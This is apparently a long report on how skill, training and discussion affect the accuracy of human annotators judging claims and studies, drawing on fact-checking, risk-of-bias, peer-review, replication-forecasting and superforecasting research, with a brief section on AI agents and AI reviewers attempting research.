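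Other studies have found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos at 2.2 on average before searching and 1.9 afterwards. That sample is small, and Aslett and colleagues again found that searching increased belief in false articles when they tested articles about the pandemic. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers judge 374 articles. Some judged an article straight away, some first had to find and link to the best evidence they could, and some first reviewed links that other crowdworkers had found. Searching for evidence and reviewing links both reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. In one of the three conditions, a panel of at least sixteen crowdworkers matched a journalist's ratings better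 than a panel of three other journalists did.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Resnick and colleagues scored judgements on all their articles, while Aslett and colleagues found that searching harmed judgements of false ones. Searching also made participants in the Aslett study more likely to believe true stories from low-quality publishers, so it could improve an annotator's overall accuracy and still mislead her about false stories.

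Extra time to think has a more consistent effect on headlines. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago and Rand, 2020) had 1,635 crowdworkers judge headlines in a hurry while remembering something else, then let them reconsider without these constraints. Reconsidering reduced their belief in false headlines but not in true ones. Thinking again probably helps most when a headline is implausible. The claim that violent crime has doubled is plausible, and to judge it an annotator needs to know how the police count offences, which they can't work out by thinking longer.

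### Checking the figure and what it implies

Suppose the police table shows 4,000 violent offences in the year before the opponent took office and 8,000 last year. In a footnote, the police explain that their new counting rules include threats and harassment, which make up 3,900 of the 8,000. Under the old rules, the total would have risen from 4,000 to 4,100.

An annotator who stops at 8,000 has found the original source and read the number correctly, so she has little reason to suspect a mistake.

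The last step is to compare what a listener would conclude with what happened. Someone who hears that violent crime has doubled will think the city is twice as dangerous, but the survey of residents shows no change, so the claim is misleading. An annotator who can choose only "true" or "false" cannot report this, and may mark the claim true because the number matches or false because she distrusts the politician.

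Separate questions let a rater record more about a claim than whether it is true overall. Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, asked 200 crowdworkers to rate 180 statements, mostly by American and Australian politicians, that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Ten people rated each statement for overall truthfulness and on seven further dimensions, including whether it was correct, whether it was neutral and whether it told only part of the story. They had to support their overall rating with a link to a web page, which they found using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own websites.

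Individual ratings were very noisy, with agreement between 0.02 and 0.08 on the scale where 0 is chance. Average ratings for overall truthfulness were more useful, since they were generally higher for statements that the fact-checkers considered more truthful. One would expect this if many of the mistakes were independent. But workers also tended to agree with statements, including false ones. Soprano and colleagues suggest that the agree-disagree scale may have caused this shared error.

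The experiment offers less evidence about misleading statements. Ratings of completeness overlapped only partly with ratings of overall truthfulness, so workers treated them as different questions. But the fact-checkers had not rated completeness, so the experiment can't show whether workers noticed when a statement left out something important. Workers took an average of 85 seconds for the overall rating, including the search, and less than ten seconds for each of the other dimensions, which is too little time for most people to find a change in police counting rules.

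### Crowds compared with fact-checkers

The most favourable evidence for crowds comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook gave the researchers articles its systems had flagged as widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about politics or health. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of these, taking up to 30 minutes on each. The 1,128 crowdworkers each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, and half of them also saw the publisher's name. The researchers combined ratings from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

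The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the articles, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.62. The average rating of 22 crowdworkers who saw the publisher correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, balanced crowd can match fact-checkers.

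The comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings and therefore easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as closely as they agreed with one another, her ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The study also had four professional journalists rate the same articles, and their average had a correlation of 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. A crowd of 22 therefore did slightly worse than one typical fact-checker would have, and clearly worse than the four journalists together. The crowd's result is still impressive, because its members had not opened the articles and spent about 36 seconds on each rating, at a cost of about $0.90 for ten ratings.

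Crowds of more than about 26 people were little more accurate than crowds of that size. A crowd of about 26 correctly sorted articles into "true" and "not true" 83% of the time when all three fact-checkers had agreed, and 74% of the time when they had not. Even when the fact-checkers agreed, the crowd was wrong about roughly one article in six. A larger crowd would probably have been wrong about most of the same articles, so one in six is a rough estimate of the share of misleading articles in such a set.

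Selecting better crowdworkers did not clearly raise this limit. Workers who knew more about politics, or did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, agreed more with the fact-checkers. Using only the better-scoring half roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, but selected crowds of 26 did not do significantly better than mixed crowds of the same size.

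Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a less encouraging result. They had fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans judge each of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication, and counted the label that most fact-checkers chose as correct. One fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time, the team reported in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021). Crowds of ordinary people stayed below 63% when their most common answer was used, and crowds with high political knowledge reached only 64%.

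### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in several ways that could have made the crowd's task easier or harder.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality publishers | Popular articles from low-quality publishers known for false stories |
| Age when judged | Often months or years | Less than 72 hours |
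| What the crowd read | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article |
| How the crowd's answers became a verdict | Average rating, with a cut-off fitted to the data | Most common label, or a model trained on the answers |

The choice of articles probably matters most. In preliminary, unpublished work that the team described in Tech Policy Press, ordinary people were much better at judging stories from mainstream publishers than from low-quality ones. If a set includes both, a crowd can do well partly by recognising the publisher or its style. That doesn't help the crowd pick out the true stories when every story comes from an unreliable publisher.

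Freshness is a plausible explanation too, since nobody may have debunked a story in its first three days. But when Aslett and colleagues had new participants judge the same false articles three to six months after publication, searching still raised belief, by 6.6 points. The increases they report imply that about a third of participants believed the articles before searching, much as when the articles were new. Waiting may not help much with obscure stories, because reliable publishers may never write about them.

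The crowd did better in the study by Allen and colleagues even though those crowdworkers did no research, so access to search can't explain the difference. Reading the whole article may have mattered, because an article gives a misleading author more room to persuade than a headline does, but neither study tested this separately.

Some of the gap comes from how the answers are combined. When Godel and colleagues trained models on the crowd's answers, most methods brought no improvement, but two reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a single fact-checker scored on that set of articles. Since these two were the best of many attempts, some of that improvement may be luck. The fact-checkers also worked below their usual standard, because they relied on internet research and did not call the people or organisations involved.

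Both studies measured agreement with fact-checkers, who disagreed among themselves, especially about political articles. Some of the crowd's apparent mistakes may therefore be the fact-checkers' mistakes. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that community checking cannot replace professionals. The experiments support this for new stories from unreliable publishers, but for a mixed set of older articles, a crowd costing less than a dollar comes close to matching one professional.

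### Questions that need a specialist

Skill at judging sources may still not be enough when the evidence itself is technical. David Rein and colleagues tested this in *GPQA* (2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists, who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field, answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

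The gap between specialists and others is probably smaller on ordinary scientific claims, because Rein and colleagues paid writers extra for questions that specialists could answer and non-specialists could not. But the result does show that a clever person with half an hour and a search engine cannot check everything. She could learn which textbook to trust by leaving the page to investigate its source, but she would not learn enough chemistry to apply it. A fact-checker can sometimes avoid this problem by finding a specialist's published verdict on the exact claim, but no such verdict exists for the questions in GPQA.

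Specialists also got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, even by the more generous count. A developer who needs reliable answers would therefore want several specialists per question, or at least a way to resolve their disagreements.

### What a careful label costs

Niwa and colleagues' work illustrates current practice for claims that nobody has checked before. Three professional annotators judged each claim separately. The researchers gave them up to ten web pages per claim, collected in advance and only from domains that an outside institution had vetted, such as government sites and established newspapers. Each annotator marked the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and copied out the passage that decided it.

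If one annotator found a passage that supported or refuted the claim and the other two found too little evidence, the researchers used the first annotator's verdict. They settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted" by majority vote. These rules resolved 98% of the verdicts on truth, and two more annotators decided the rest after discussion. For each claim, the three judgements together took about nine minutes and cost about $7.50, roughly eight times the cost of ten quick ratings from crowdworkers in the study by Allen and colleagues.

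Letting one annotator with evidence outvote two without it protects against some shared errors, such as when two annotators miss a passage that the third finds. It would not help with the crime claim, because annotators read the pages in a fixed order and stopped once they could decide. All three might stop at the police table and mark the claim as supported. Even if one went on to find the survey of residents, the other two would outvote her, because they could cite the table as evidence.

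To check quality, two more annotators judged 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. These annotators received the passage that the original verdict relied on, so the check showed that people read the same passage in the same way, but not whether a better passage existed.

### Which claims need skill

Ordinary annotators are good enough when a claim is clearly worded and the first reliable page they find settles it. For example, Niwa and colleagues checked the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. An official page that says the service is free refutes it, and most people who read that page will reach the same verdict. Crowds are also a reasonable choice for sorting large numbers of older news stories, if the developer can accept errors in about one in six clear cases.

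Skill in judging sources is worth paying for when the obvious evidence is misleading, as with new stories from unreliable publishers, organisations with deceptively official names, and accurate statistics that give a false impression. The developer needs people who will check other sources and find out how a statistic was produced. Neither a doctorate nor an instruction to search ensures that someone will do this. Technical claims need people trained in the field, unless a trustworthy specialist has already published an answer.

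Perhaps only part of the check needs a skilled annotator. Once that person has attached the footnote and the survey to the crime claim, ordinary annotators could probably agree that the claim is misleading, just as the annotators who rechecked the Japanese claims mostly agreed once they had the right passage. A developer could then pay skilled annotators to find evidence and leave much of the labelling to cheaper ones.

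## Judging the quality of a study

"Is this study good?" is a vaguer question than "Is this claim true?" "Good" may mean that the design is free of bias, the statistics are sound, the result would replicate, or the result matters. A study can do well on one of these and badly on another, so an annotator needs to know which one the developer is asking about.

### Four meanings of quality

Suppose researchers test a herbal capsule on 40 students who sleep badly. A computer picks 20 students to take the herb, and the other 20 take identical dummy capsules. Neither the students nor the researchers know who is taking which, and nobody drops out. The researchers measure ten outcomes, such as hours of sleep and tiredness the next day, and report all of them. The herb group falls asleep faster, with a p-value of 0.04, but the other nine outcomes show no clear difference. The researchers conclude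 that the herb helps people fall asleep.

A design is biased if it would tend to give a wrong answer in a particular direction however many people took part. The meditation study had this problem, but the herb trial did not. Its sample of forty people is small, which makes the result imprecise but not biased, so an annotator should rate the trial's risk of bias as low.

The statistics are weaker. A p-value of 0.04 means that if the herb did nothing, a difference at least this large would appear on that outcome 4% of the time. But the researchers looked at ten outcomes. If the herb did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.005 here, and 0.04 is well above that.

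To judge whether the finding would replicate, an annotator has to guess two numbers that are not in the paper. Suppose herbs like this one affect one outcome in ten, and a trial this small detects a real effect 30% of the time. If such trials measured 1,000 outcomes, they would detect 30 of the 100 real effects, and 5% of the other 900 outcomes, or 45, would be significant by chance. Only 30 of the 75 significant results, or 40%, would be real, so even a large and careful repeat of the trial would probably fail to reproduce the finding.

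One annotator might call the question important because bad sleep is common and the herb is cheap, while another might think that falling asleep a few minutes sooner hardly matters.

Two annotators could agree about all of this and still score the trial differently, one giving it three out of ten and the other eight, because they weigh the four meanings differently. Asking about each meaning separately, as Coyne recommends for chatbot answers, removes that source of disagreement. Medical researchers have measured how much disagreement remains after the question is split.

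### How well reviewers agree about bias

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a rubric for just one of these meanings. In its original version, reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear on several points, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how they handled patients who dropped out.

*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compares the ratings of Cochrane review authors with those of an outside panel for 108 trials of physical therapy. Agreement on the overall risk of bias was 0.02, barely above chance. Median agreement on individual points was 0.19, but agreement reached 0.62 on how the researchers generated the random sequence, a fairly concrete matter. For 45 of the trials, the Cochrane authors chose "high" and the panel chose "unclear". Both labels are reasons for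 caution, so part of the gap may reflect different habits about which label to use when a paper leaves out a detail.

Individual review teams seem to follow their own habits fairly consistently. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* reports that reviewers gave different ratings to trials with the same written explanation in only 34 of 729 reviews. In one of those, the reviewers wrote "No missing data" for several trials but rated some low risk and others unclear. Much of the disagreement probably arises between teams, each with its own unwritten rules.

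Cochrane's revised tool, RoB 2, was meant to increase reliability. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes its five domains, each with several specific questions, and an algorithm that suggests a rating from the answers. More detailed questions did not produce agreement by themselves. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people apply the tool to 70 trials, which took an average of 28 minutes per trial. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.16. It was 0.45 for the randomisation process but only 0.04 for one version of the domain on departures from the intended treatment. The researchers list unfamiliar terminology and poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter among the causes, although the tool was demanding even for people with substantial expertise in reviewing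 evidence.

Written instructions specific to the subject helped more. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters first assessed five trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis and agreed slightly less than chance would predict (−0.15). The team then wrote instructions for answering each question for this treatment and disease. With these instructions, agreement rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on eleven more. The practice round and writing the instructions took about 40 hours, but the average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

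da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training*, did include a comparison group. They randomly assigned four physical therapy students, none of whom had rated bias before, to two kinds of training in the original tool. All four attended an hour's lecture. Two of them also received detailed decision rules, rated ten practice papers and discussed their ratings with an experienced rater, for a total of about eight hours. Each pair then rated 56 trials, settled its differences by discussion, and had its ratings compared with those of two experienced raters.

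On how to treat missing data, agreement with the experienced raters was 0.10 for the pair with minimal training and about 0.62 for the pair with full training. The fully trained pair also did better on every other point, but only one other difference was statistically significant. With two people in each group, some of the gap could reflect individual differences. One of the experienced raters had also given the training, so the students learned his interpretation of the rules, and adopting it raised their agreement scores.

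Training had an even larger effect on how often the students agreed with each other. Before discussion, the fully trained pair agreed at 0.93 or above on every point, while the other pair never got above 0.38. But the fully trained students agreed only at 0.41 with the experienced raters on whether the people who measured the outcomes knew which treatment patients had received, even though they agreed perfectly with each other. If the experienced raters were right, training had taught both students the same mistake. A developer who checked only the students' agreement with each other would have trusted those labels most.

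### Two committees for one paper

Reviewers for scientific conferences judge something closer to overall quality. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that did not see each other's reviews.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other had accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a larger repeat in 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions with the same acceptance rate. Those 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing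 the reviews, which the researchers counted as agreement. Without them, the rate of disagreement is 27%.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but both chose only three of the same papers. For 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed among themselves, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

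Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes concerned how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. More skilled or thorough reviewers could reduce the second kind of disagreement, but they might still differ about what a contribution is worth. About a third of the time, even co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

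Two committees could also agree and both be wrong. As an outside check, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, there was almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher-scoring ones tended to receive more citations.

Citations are a rough measure of a paper's importance and weak evidence of whether it is correct. Accepted papers also have a narrow range of scores, which makes any relation between scores and citations harder to detect. Still, together with the disagreement over special presentations, the result suggests that reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than at ranking good ones. A developer could reasonably use such labels to teach a model to reject poor studies, but should be wary of using them to teach it to rank good ones.

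### What one expert's score can teach a model

Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in reviewers' scores into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, how generous each reviewer is in general, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After correcting for generosity, they found that the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27. On this estimate, about half of the remaining variation in expert scores reflects opinions that other experts do not share.

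The true share may be larger. If reviewers have a correlation of r with one another, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers should have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.5 and three reviewers per committee, the predicted correlation between the committees' average scores is 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and about 0.58 in 2021, with at least three reviewers for nearly every paper. These correlations imply that r is only about 0.3. Reviewers on the same committee can influence one another's scores, which may have made the shared part look too large in 2014.

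Suppose a model perfectly predicts the shared part of the reviewers' judgements but has no information about their personal opinions. The table gives the highest correlation the model's scores could have with the reviewers' scores if r is 0.3.

| Reviewers averaged per paper | Correlation between two such averages | Highest correlation for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
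| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A developer who tests the model against one reviewer's scores would therefore see a correlation of 0.55 and might conclude that the model is mediocre. She would also need many papers to distinguish it from a slightly worse model. For testing, several expert scores on each study are much more useful than one.

When a different expert scores each study, their personal opinions are close to random error, and a model can learn what the experts share from one score per study. If one expert scores every study, the model will learn her preferences, such as a dislike of small samples or a fondness for clever theory, along with whatever she gets right. Training on more of her scores would only teach it those preferences more precisely.

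### Replication as an answer key

Replication offers an outside check on experts' judgements, because other researchers can test the same question on new data and see whether the result appears again. An annotator can predict whether a result will replicate, and the developer can score the prediction once the outcome is known.

The largest source of such answers is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It collected claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 164 of the papers, and 49% of the attempts succeeded. This counts success by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The effects they found were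 on average less than half as large as the original ones (correlations of 0.10 against 0.25).

Whether a study replicates depends on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied thirteen criteria to the replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. An annotator who expects a smaller effect in the same direction could be right by one criterion and wrong by another, so a developer has to state the criterion when asking whether a study will replicate.

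Replication also measures only one kind of quality, since a study can replicate even when its conclusion is badly supported. If other researchers repeated the meditation study with new volunteers, they would probably find the same difference, because the people who sign up would again differ from those who don't.

SCORE tested two other kinds of quality in the same literature. When researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data, they got at least roughly the same result for 74% of 143 papers. In a separate test of 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each chose a reasonable way to analyse the data. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their analyses gave nearly the same numerical result. The Center for Open Science reports that the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related. How well an annotator judges one of them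 is therefore poor evidence of how well she would judge the others.

### Who can predict replications

In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay out only if a replication succeeds. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively give the replication about a 70% chance. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by buying or selling, so people with better information have a reason to move it.

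In *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, Gordon, Pfeiffer and colleagues analyse four large replication projects that had prediction markets on which findings would replicate. One was the psychology project for which Anna Dreber and colleagues ran a market in 2015. Another, which Colin Camerer and colleagues published in 2018, repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Orbiter reported that 13 of them replicated and that researchers were good at predicting which. Across the four projects, the markets gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% for 73% of the 103 findings, according to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025). That is well above the accuracy of always giving the same answer, since about half of published findings in these fields replicate.

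Researchers have also done badly at predicting whether findings will hold up. In a project that tested whether established theories held in new settings, forecasts from markets and surveys were each right only half the time. In another project, experts who had written an average of about 90 papers each predicted the results of five repeated experiments on mice. None of the five replicated, and the experts were right in only 30% of cases. Most of their mistakes came from expecting the original result to appear again.

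People without research training can do part of the task. Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020) describes a study by Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. They asked 233 people, including crowdworkers and first-year psychology students, to predict whether 27 studies would replicate. Participants who read only a short plain-language description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw the strength of the original evidence, given as a number with an explanation such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time. They could use a statistical judgement someone else had already made, much as ordinary annotators can judge a claim once a skilled person has found the right source.

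### Structured discussion

The repliCATS project, one of two teams that collected human predictions for SCORE, used discussion instead of a market. Its method is the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each participant reads the paper and the claim alone. She then privately gives a lowest plausible probability that the claim will replicate, a highest one and a best estimate, with her reasons.
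2. The participants see one another's estimates and reasons and discuss them.
3. Each participant privately gives a second set of estimates, which she may or may not have changed.
4. The organisers combine the second-round estimates mathematically into one score for the claim.

Participants read alone before the discussion because the most confident speaker could otherwise draw the others toward her view before they had formed their own. Reading alone also means that one of them may notice the ten outcomes in the herb trial when the rest have missed them, and she can then tell the others in the discussion. The second estimate is also private, so nobody has to agree in public.

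*repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, reports that the team used the protocol on 4,000 published claims, after a pilot with 25 more, and calculated scores with 38 ways of combining estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compares the project's forecasts with those of Replication Markets, a team that used surveys and prediction markets. The repliCATS forecasts were right for 76% of claims with known outcomes and the Replication Markets forecasts for 78%. These figures come from each team's best-performing measure, so they may slightly overstate the accuracy of both. They are still good results, given that about half of the claims replicated.

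A smaller part of the project compared 88 beginners with 98 more experienced participants. Both groups used the IDEA protocol on 100 claims from COVID-19 preprints, which journals had not yet reviewed. The experienced group had more education, more publications and better scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Other researchers then ran replications of 29 of the claims. Beginners classified 69% correctly and experienced participants 61%, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the study's main measure of accuracy.

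Neither group did much better than a person who predicted success every time, who would have been right for 19 of the 29 claims (66%). The beginners got about one more claim right than that, and the experienced group did worse. Both groups' estimates correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.18 and 0.25), and with only 29 claims, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero. The study therefore gives no sign that experience helped, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Beginners changed their estimates more after discussion than experienced participants did. Their average forecast moved from 66.8% to 69.1%, slightly further from the true rate.

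### AI systems as judges of research

DARPA originally wanted machines to do this work. Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2019) quotes its request for automated confidence scores at least as reliable as human experts' best methods. Three teams built systems to produce these scores, but none consistently predicted which claims would replicate. However, SCORE began in 2019, so its results are weak evidence of how well the much stronger language models released since would do.

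Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about those models in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, although their main purpose was to test whether AI systems can do research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent (an AI system that can run programs and experiments by itself) built on the model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments, to produce a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

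They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering without trouble, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. In one case, the agent tried a few ways to detect a problem from inside a model, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

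The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, but it usually chose "weak reject" where the human experts saw clear failures. It listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Someone who has spent months on a question knows which criticisms are fatal, but the AI reviewers in this experiment mostly didn't convey that.

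Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the agents' reviewing system recognises quality, because both papers were bad and a system that rejects everything would have looked equally good. The human verdicts have limits too. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. With only two papers and no independent second panel, the experiment cannot measure how far other specialists would have agreed, though reviewers are most likely to agree on scores this low. The method also requires reviewers who have already done the research and can spend days on a review.

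### Skill, training or discussion

No study has compared skill, training and discussion on the same task, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of judgement. Training has the largest measured effect. Eight hours of instruction and practice took novices from almost no agreement with experienced raters to fairly good agreement on one of the hardest points, and a written guide had a similar effect on a team that was already expert. Both results measure only agreement, so the guide has to be correct, because training will spread any mistake in it.

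The effect of discussion is less clear. The IDEA protocol did well in SCORE, but prediction markets did equally well without group discussion, so IDEA's success may come mainly from combining several informed judgements. In the risk-of-bias experiment, the pair with minimal training discussed every disagreement, but their ratings on missing data were still far from those of the experienced raters.

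General research experience has not clearly made people better at predicting whether studies will replicate. Specialist knowledge probably matters more when the task is to notice that a proof is wrong, recognise that earlier work has already answered the question, or decide which of many faults is fatal. There is little direct evidence for this, but one reason to expect it is that a general guide cannot list every such fault in advance.

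For questions such as whether the meditation study assigned people at random, a developer should start with precise written instructions and a day of training, and have experts write the instructions and check the results. For predictions of replication, she should buy several independent judgements per study and combine them. For flaws that only someone in the field would notice, she needs specialists, and more than one per study if their scores will be used as a test.

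## What epistemic skill is and how to test annotators for it

Epistemic skill is the ability to reach accurate, well-calibrated judgements by finding and weighing evidence. An annotator is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. For example, when she says she is 70% sure, she is right about 70% of the time. Knowledge, intelligence, diligence and honesty all help, but a person can have any one of them and still misjudge a claim such as "violent crime has doubled".

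Annotators can be knowledgeable, intelligent, hard-working or honest and still lack epistemic skill. A retired police officer may know how his force counts offences, but reject a politician's claim about crime without opening the table because he dislikes the politician. A brilliant student may use her intelligence mostly to defend her first guess. A hard-working annotator may spend an hour collecting articles that repeat the figure without asking where it came from, and an honest one may accurately report what he believes after reading only a headline. Someone can also have the skill without these other qualities. A former fact-checker who knows little about crime would think to look for a footnote on counting rules, but late on a Friday she marks the claim true without looking and says she checked it.

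A wrong label can therefore come from a lack of skill or a lack of effort. Pay and monitoring might get the fact-checker to open the table, but they help much less when someone has never heard of counting rules.

### Scoring confidence

Forecasting tournaments measure the accuracy of probability judgements with the Brier score. As *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) defines it, one takes the probability a person gave to each possible answer, subtracts 1 if the answer was correct or 0 if it was not, squares the differences and adds them up. With two possible answers, a person who gave the correct one a probability of p scores

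(1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)²

Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each judge 100 claims and get 70 right. Each time, Ruth says she is 70% sure and Daniel says he is 95% sure.

| | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (70% sure) | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Daniel (95% sure) | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.545 |

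Daniel is right as often as Ruth, but he scores worse than someone who says 50% to everything. A developer who weighted his votes by his stated confidence would also give them too much influence. Under the logarithmic weights for independent annotators, a vote at 95% confidence counts for 2.94 and a vote at 70% counts for 0.85, so Daniel would outvote three people as accurate as he is.

Neither of them can improve their expected score by reporting a confidence they don't have. If Ruth has a 70% chance of being right, she gets the best average score by saying 70%.

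She could do better by learning which claims she understands. A third annotator might be 90% sure of half the claims and get 90% of those right, and be 50% sure of the rest and get half of those right. She also gets 70 claims right and is as well calibrated as Ruth, but her average score is 0.34. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to separate the claims one knows from the claims one doesn't. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) found that most people in its forecasting data were fairly well calibrated, and that the best forecasters stood out mainly by their discrimination.

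### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting provides the best evidence on whether some people keep doing better than others, because forecasts can be checked against what later happens. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded tournaments in which five university teams predicted political and economic events, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events.

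Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end, the project ranked the volunteers by Brier score and invited the top 2% to become superforecasters. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the project gave them the median score for any question they skipped. Otherwise, they could have risen in the ranking by answering only easy questions. Comparing annotators by raw accuracy can be misleading for the same reason if they label different batches of items, since some batches may be easier than others.

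*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the top 2% of forecasters stayed highly accurate two years running. If they had mostly been lucky, they would have fallen back toward the average in the second year. About 70% of them kept their superforecaster status from one year to the next, according to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*.

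The superforecasters' record makes the skill look more stable than it is, though, because the project put them in elite teams after selecting them. Among forecasters generally, Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's ranks in successive seasons. A typical member of the top 2% is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, so with a correlation of 0.4, members of this group should average only about one standard deviation above it the following season. The superforecasters did not fall back this way, probably in part because the teams helped them. Mellers similarly concluded that the project had partly discovered and partly created them.

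Atanasov and Himmelstein found cleaner evidence in 515 volunteers who worked alone. They split each person's questions randomly into two halves, and accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other. The correlation was 0.54 for 547 crowdworkers in a later tournament and 0.36 for volunteers who had signed up on the open web. Differences in accuracy between annotators are therefore not only due to luck, even among crowdworkers.

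Some of this stability comes from diligence. How often people revised their forecasts was almost perfectly consistent across questions (0.98), and those who revised more often were more accurate. But the correlation between halves was still 0.68 using only each person's first forecast on each question, so people also differed reliably in something other than how often they revised.

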